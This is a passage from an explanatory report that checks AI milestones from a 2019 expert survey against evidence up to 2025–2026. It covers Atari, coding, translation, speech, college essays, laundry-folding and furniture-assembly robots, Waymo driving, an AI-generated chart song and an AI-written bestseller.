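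Difficulty seems the better explanation up to 2022, because teams kept entering and kept losing. Since then, lack of effort is more plausible, because AI has improved enormously and an obvious test would be to enter a leading current system in the contest. Some researchers have returned to the game. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests AI agents on 34 levels, where they see a screenshot and choose each shot. But those levels come from the first chapter of the published game, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could beat the best humans on new ones. The verdict is that the milestone has not been met. If the match against humans no longer takes place, it could stay unmet however well AI plays.

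### Five shorter cases

For the remaining milestones, the verdict usually depends on a few words in the description.

| Milestone | 50% year, 2019 survey | Wording that decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2024.3 | "all Atari games" | Shown but not tested as worded (2020) |
| Beat human speed records in open-world games | 2025.5 | "surpassing human performance" | Not met |
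| Write simple Python code from examples | 2028.3 | "given only a specification" and some examples | Met as worded (2021) |
| Explain moves in computer games | 2029.3 | "any computer game"; "helps a novice human to improve" | Shown but not tested as worded (2022) |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 2034.6 | "after spending time in a virtual world" | Shown but not tested as worded (2025) |

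**Atari.** Zhang and colleagues count this milestone as reached because Agent57, a DeepMind system, beat the human benchmark on 57 games in March 2020. Levermore and Alexander both marked the corresponding 2016 task as unmet. The 57 are only some of the hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable games, so the same method would probably work on most of the others. Respondents probably had the 57 in mind too, since they were the standard test. If the milestone means those 57 games, it was met four years before its 50% year.

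**Speed records.** In Minecraft, one of the games the description mentions, the best human players can finish a newly generated world in under ten minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) presented the first program to learn to collect diamonds in the game without human examples. Collecting diamonds is far short of finishing the game, let alone at record speed. This assessment is based on results up to 2025.

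**Python.** Anyone can now give a public model only the specification and examples that the milestone describes and get back a working program that sorts a list. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021. Sorting programs are among the most common examples in programming courses, so every modern language model has seen many of them, and critics of a "met" verdict say that such a model has been given far more than a specification and some examples. But the description seems to limit what the system receives with the task, and it doesn't mention training. Other descriptions in the survey do limit training. The Atari one, for instance, rules out learning from human demonstrations.

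AI has since gone far beyond this level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the Algorithm Division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 and beat every human finalist.

Levermore and Alexander both counted the milestone for explaining game moves as met by early 2023, but the evidence was weak. In informal trials, ChatGPT gave sensible reasons for its moves in Scrabble and described what Agent57 might be doing in an imagined Atari game. The Atari example tested little because there were no real moves to explain. The milestone's description also requires the explanations to help a beginner improve. Testing that would mean teaching some beginners with the explanations and others without them, across many games, and comparing their play.

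**Equations of a virtual world.** *NewtonBench* (2025) comes close to this task. It gave AI agents simulated physical systems governed by altered versions of real laws, and the agents had to run experiments and write down the hidden law. The best models often succeeded in simple systems, but did much worse as the systems became more complex or the measurements noisier. The agents chose settings for an experiment and read the results, whereas the survey describes something closer to a game world, in which an agent might throw a ball around and then write down the differential equations of its motion.

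## What has been reached in language, perception, physical work and popular culture

A computer can check a proof or run a sorting program, but testing most of the other thirteen milestones requires people. Someone has to fold the same shirts as the robot, listen to the recordings or buy the novel. A system may therefore be able to do a task for years before anyone shows that it meets the milestone.

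The 2016 survey included eleven of these thirteen, and Levermore counted only two, transcribing speech and grouping images, as reached by February 2023. Except for the hit song, the evidence below runs only to the end of 2025, so newer results may already have overturned the "not met" verdicts.

### Language and perception

| Milestone | 50% year, 2019 survey | Wording still untested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
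| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2024.8 | "by an expert listener" | Shown but not tested as worded |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024.9 | "a variety of accents" | Shown but not tested as worded |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2025.4 | None | Met as worded (2021) |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2025.5 | "most popular languages" | Shown but not tested as worded |
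| Provide telephone banking | 2025.9 | "without annoying customers more than humans" | Shown but not tested as worded |
| Recognise an object after seeing one image | 2030.5 | "as well as a typical human can" | Shown but not tested as worded |

**Reading aloud.** Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people short clips of real voices and of AI clones of specific people's voices. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real recordings. But these were ordinary listeners, and a sound engineer might notice flaws they missed. A long passage with dialogue also gives a synthetic voice more chances to go wrong than a short clip.

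**Transcription.** *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared how well British listeners and several programs recognized the same speech in noise or through a face mask. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. The study used British English, so it doesn't cover the "variety of accents" in the milestone's description.

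**Grouping images.** Computer scientists call this task novel class discovery, and the milestone's description closely matches their standard test. In *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (2021), Fini and colleagues trained a program on 882 labelled categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It then sorted unlabelled pictures from 30 other categories with about 90% accuracy. The researchers told the program how many groups to look for, which made the task easier, but the milestone's description doesn't rule this out or require human-level accuracy. Respondents who answered the fixed-years question gave the milestone a median 98% chance of being reached within ten years.

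**Translation.** The Conference on Machine Translation compares systems every year. Its 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* by Kocmi and colleagues, found that a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the best systems for most of the eleven language pairs. The pairs included Czech and Chinese, two of the three difficult languages named in the milestone, but not Arabic. The conference compares systems with professional translators, although the milestone requires only the standard of an untrained bilingual person. Researchers have little reason to recruit untrained bilinguals to test the milestone as worded, because professionals provide a harder test.

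**Telephone banking.** AI voice agents can hold a conversation, look up an account and order a new card. It is less clear whether customers find them more annoying than human staff, and banks rarely publish such comparisons. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision the next month and apologised, after the staff's union said call volumes were rising. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but it is weak evidence of how well the bot handled each call.

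**Recognising an object from one image.** Current models can take a single reference photograph and look for the same object in other pictures. It is harder to choose a test object that is new to them. The survey's example is a platypus, which any model trained on internet pictures has seen many times. A fair test would use newly made objects and give people the same single photograph.

### The college history essay

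This milestone requires AI to write ten pages that would earn high marks in a college history class and get past plagiarism detectors. The survey's forecast gives a 50% chance of this by 2026.9, or late November 2026.

*The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (Yeadon and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the subject than its title suggests, because the essays, though for a university physics module, answered questions about the history and philosophy of science, such as whether there was a scientific revolution in seventeenth-century Europe. The team used OpenAI's models of the time to generate ten submissions of five 300-word essays each, and five people marked each submission independently.

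The average mark was 71%, the same as the module's usual average and just above the 70% that normally earns a first, the highest class of degree in Britain. Two plagiarism checkers found little overlap with existing text, 2% and 7%. By early 2023, AI had written history essays that earned high grades and passed plagiarism detectors, though the essays were very short.

A second study, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* by Scarfe and colleagues (2024), tested AI writing under more realistic conditions. The researchers invented 33 students at a British university and used their names to submit answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 for take-home exams in five psychology modules. The answers ranged from short paragraphs to 1,500-word essays. The markers didn't know about the experiment.

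The markers noticed nothing wrong with 94% of the AI submissions, which scored half a grade higher on average than the real students' work. Real students did better only in the final-year module. This exception matters for the milestone because a 10-page essay is more like final-year work than a short first-year exam answer.

Neither study used essays of the right length. Ten double-spaced pages are about 2,500 to 3,000 words, roughly twice as long as the longest essays in the psychology study. A longer essay needs a coherent argument and real references, and early language models often invented references. But since 2025, several companies have offered research tools that search the web and write cited reports at least this long, so length alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.

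The plagiarism clause has become ambiguous since 2019. Plagiarism detectors at that time compared an essay with existing texts, and newly written AI prose passes that check easily. Some companies that sell these detectors now also sell tools that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the best commercial tool almost never mistook AI text for human writing or human writing for AI text. An unedited AI essay would probably fail such a check.

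The older meaning seems right, because respondents would have had it in mind. The verdict is still "shown but not tested as worded", since nobody has published blind grades for 10-page AI essays in a college history class. A history department could settle the question in one term by mixing a few such essays in with its students' work.

### Laundry, LEGO and flat-pack furniture

The standard for laundry is the median clothing store employee, and the 50% year was 2026.2. The two-armed robot in *SpeedFolding* (Avigal and colleagues, 2022) picked up a crumpled garment, smoothed it out and folded it in under two minutes on average, and succeeded 93% of the time. It folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier robots.

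Nobody seems to have timed the median store employee, but even at a slow 30 seconds per T-shirt, a person would fold 120 an hour, at least three times as many as the robot.

Later robots are more versatile and reliable. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that practice and corrections had more than doubled the amount of work its robots completed on some of their hardest tasks. The robots folded many kinds of clothing, including items they had not seen before. A few more gains of that size would be enough to match a store employee. Public evidence up to the end of 2025 showed robots that could fold laundry, but not as fast as a store employee, so the milestone was not met.

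The LEGO milestone was not met. Although its 50% year is 2028.4, it is further away because a robot must be able to assemble "any LEGO set". *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, by Pun and colleagues (2025), presented a system that designs brick models from a written description, and two robot arms built some of the designs. But the system used only eight types of ordinary rectangular brick, and its software already contained the exact position of each one. Commercial sets have hundreds of different parts, some tiny or flexible, and the robot would have to work from the printed instructions.

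Before the survey, two robot arms had already assembled the frame of an IKEA chair. Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham report in *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?* (2018) that this took about 20 minutes, more than half of which was spent planning the movements. The researchers had programmed the order of the steps, whereas a robot attempting the milestone would be given only "the standard instructions manual".

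More recently, *Manual2Skill* (Tie and colleagues, 2025) used a model that understands both images and text to turn the drawings in a furniture manual into a plan for a robot. To meet the milestone, a single robot would still have to read the manual, handle the parts and assemble the whole chair faster than the median person. No robot had done this in any public result by the end of 2025, so the milestone was not met. Its 50% year is 2028.9.

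### Driving

There is much better evidence on the driving milestone, which has a 50% year of 2028.8, than on the other physical tasks. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers, using the miles the taxis had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by January 2025.

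In a study of Waymo's cars, crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas, and injuries to pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Most of the study's authors worked for Waymo, but a separate analysis of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, also found large reductions. Waymo's own figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

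The milestone compares the car with the *median* human driver, though, while crash statistics describe the average. A fairly small group of drunk, distracted or reckless drivers causes a large share of crashes, so the median driver is safer than the average suggests. A reduction of 85% or 90% is large enough that the car may well be safer than the median driver too, but these figures don't compare the two directly.

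The requirement of "a wide range of driving conditions" is harder to satisfy. The four cities have complicated traffic but hardly any snow or ice, and Waymo didn't open motorway trips to the public until November 2025.

The description also defines "driving better" as driving "more safely and efficiently", and Waymo's safety studies don't measure efficiency. One incident suggests the cars could still fall short of this standard. When a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the road, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers mostly treated the junctions as four-way stops and carried on. The cars appear to meet the safety requirement where Waymo operates, but the milestone as a whole has been shown but not tested as worded.

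### A song in the US Top 40

To reach this milestone, AI must produce a song that enters the US Top 40 and "output the complete song as an audio file". The milestone's 50% year is 2031.2. Respondents to the two forms of the question disagreed strongly. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 50% chance within five and a half years, while the median answer to the fixed-years question was a 15% chance within five years.

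Based on chart positions up to 4 August 2026, no AI-generated song had reached the US Top 40, so the milestone was not met. The song that came closest, "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, the main US singles chart. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated song to enter that chart.

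Even if "Rubberz" had climbed another eighteen places, people would still have disagreed about whether it counted. Fenix Flexin and his producer spent months denying that AI had generated the song. Another producer, Medasin, then showed how easily a music program called Treblo could imitate the song's vocals, and pointed out that the name of one of its audio files included Treblo's former name. Treblo released a tool to detect its own output, with a stated false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. When Stereogum tried the tool on "Rubberz", the result was "Very likely Treblo".

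Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that Fenix Flexin has since admitted to using AI, but says it had nothing to do with the recording process. Medasin thinks that Treblo generated the song and that the rapper recorded his own voice over it to make it look real. If Medasin is right, the program output a complete song, although the version people heard also contained a human performance. The program did much less if Fenix Flexin's account is correct.

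AI songs have done better on specialist charts, which don't count towards the milestone. "Walk My Walk", by the virtual artist Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

### Why sales are a different kind of test

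A song's chart position depends on more than its quality. Fenix Flexin already had an audience from his rap group, Shoreline Mafia, and he shared parts of "Rubberz" before its release. The argument over AI then brought the song more attention. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that streaming services receive tens of thousands of AI songs every day, and the same file uploaded by an unknown person would have competed with them. An AI system could therefore write a song that is good enough for the Top 40 but never gets close to it.

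The opposite mistake is also possible, because a song could reach the Top 40 without anyone outside the studio knowing that AI made it. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) describes a study in which nearly 40% of new music releases were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The people who submitted those tracks had labelled about a third of them as human-made.

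Artists have reasons to keep quiet about using AI, since some listeners object to AI music and the rules for charts are changing. In July 2026 the three largest record companies proposed that a song be eligible for the charts only if a human mainly created it, any AI tool used was licensed, and nobody manipulated its streaming numbers. In August the Australian industry excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts but still allowed AI-assisted ones, as TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia* (2026) reports.

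If the US charts adopted the record companies' proposal, the milestone could become nearly impossible to reach. The chart would exclude songs that AI had produced from start to finish, which would satisfy the survey's description, and the mainly human songs it still allowed would not. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) points out that the new rules apply to AI recordings but do not cover AI-assisted writing. A singer could therefore have a hit with a song that AI wrote, but it would not meet the milestone, which also requires the AI to produce the audio.

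### A *New York Times* bestseller

The bestseller milestone, "Write a novel that reaches the New York Times best-seller list," has a 50% year of 2034.1. By the end of 2025, no novel on the list was publicly known to have been written by AI, so the milestone had not been met.

AI can produce enough text for a novel, and short passages can be very good. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words in which trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. Their preference reversed once the researchers had trained a model further on each author's books. But a novel is about two hundred times as long as these passages, and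 readers must want to finish it and recommend it to others.

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Haverals and Martin showed people pairs of passages and varied the authorship labels. People were about 14 percentage points more likely to choose a passage when it was labeled as human-written. A publisher that openly sold an AI novel would also have to overcome this preference, although curiosity might help the first such book.

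Promotion could matter even more than it does for a song. The newspaper bases its list on sales reported by bookshops and other retailers, and a celebrity's name can sell many copies in the first week whoever wrote the book. Ghostwriting is common in publishing, so readers might not hear about an AI ghostwriter. The survey's description doesn't require the author to disclose the use of AI or specify how much human editing is allowed. Running AI detectors on each week's bestsellers might expose pages written by a model, but would be much less likely to catch a plot that AI invented and a person wrote up.
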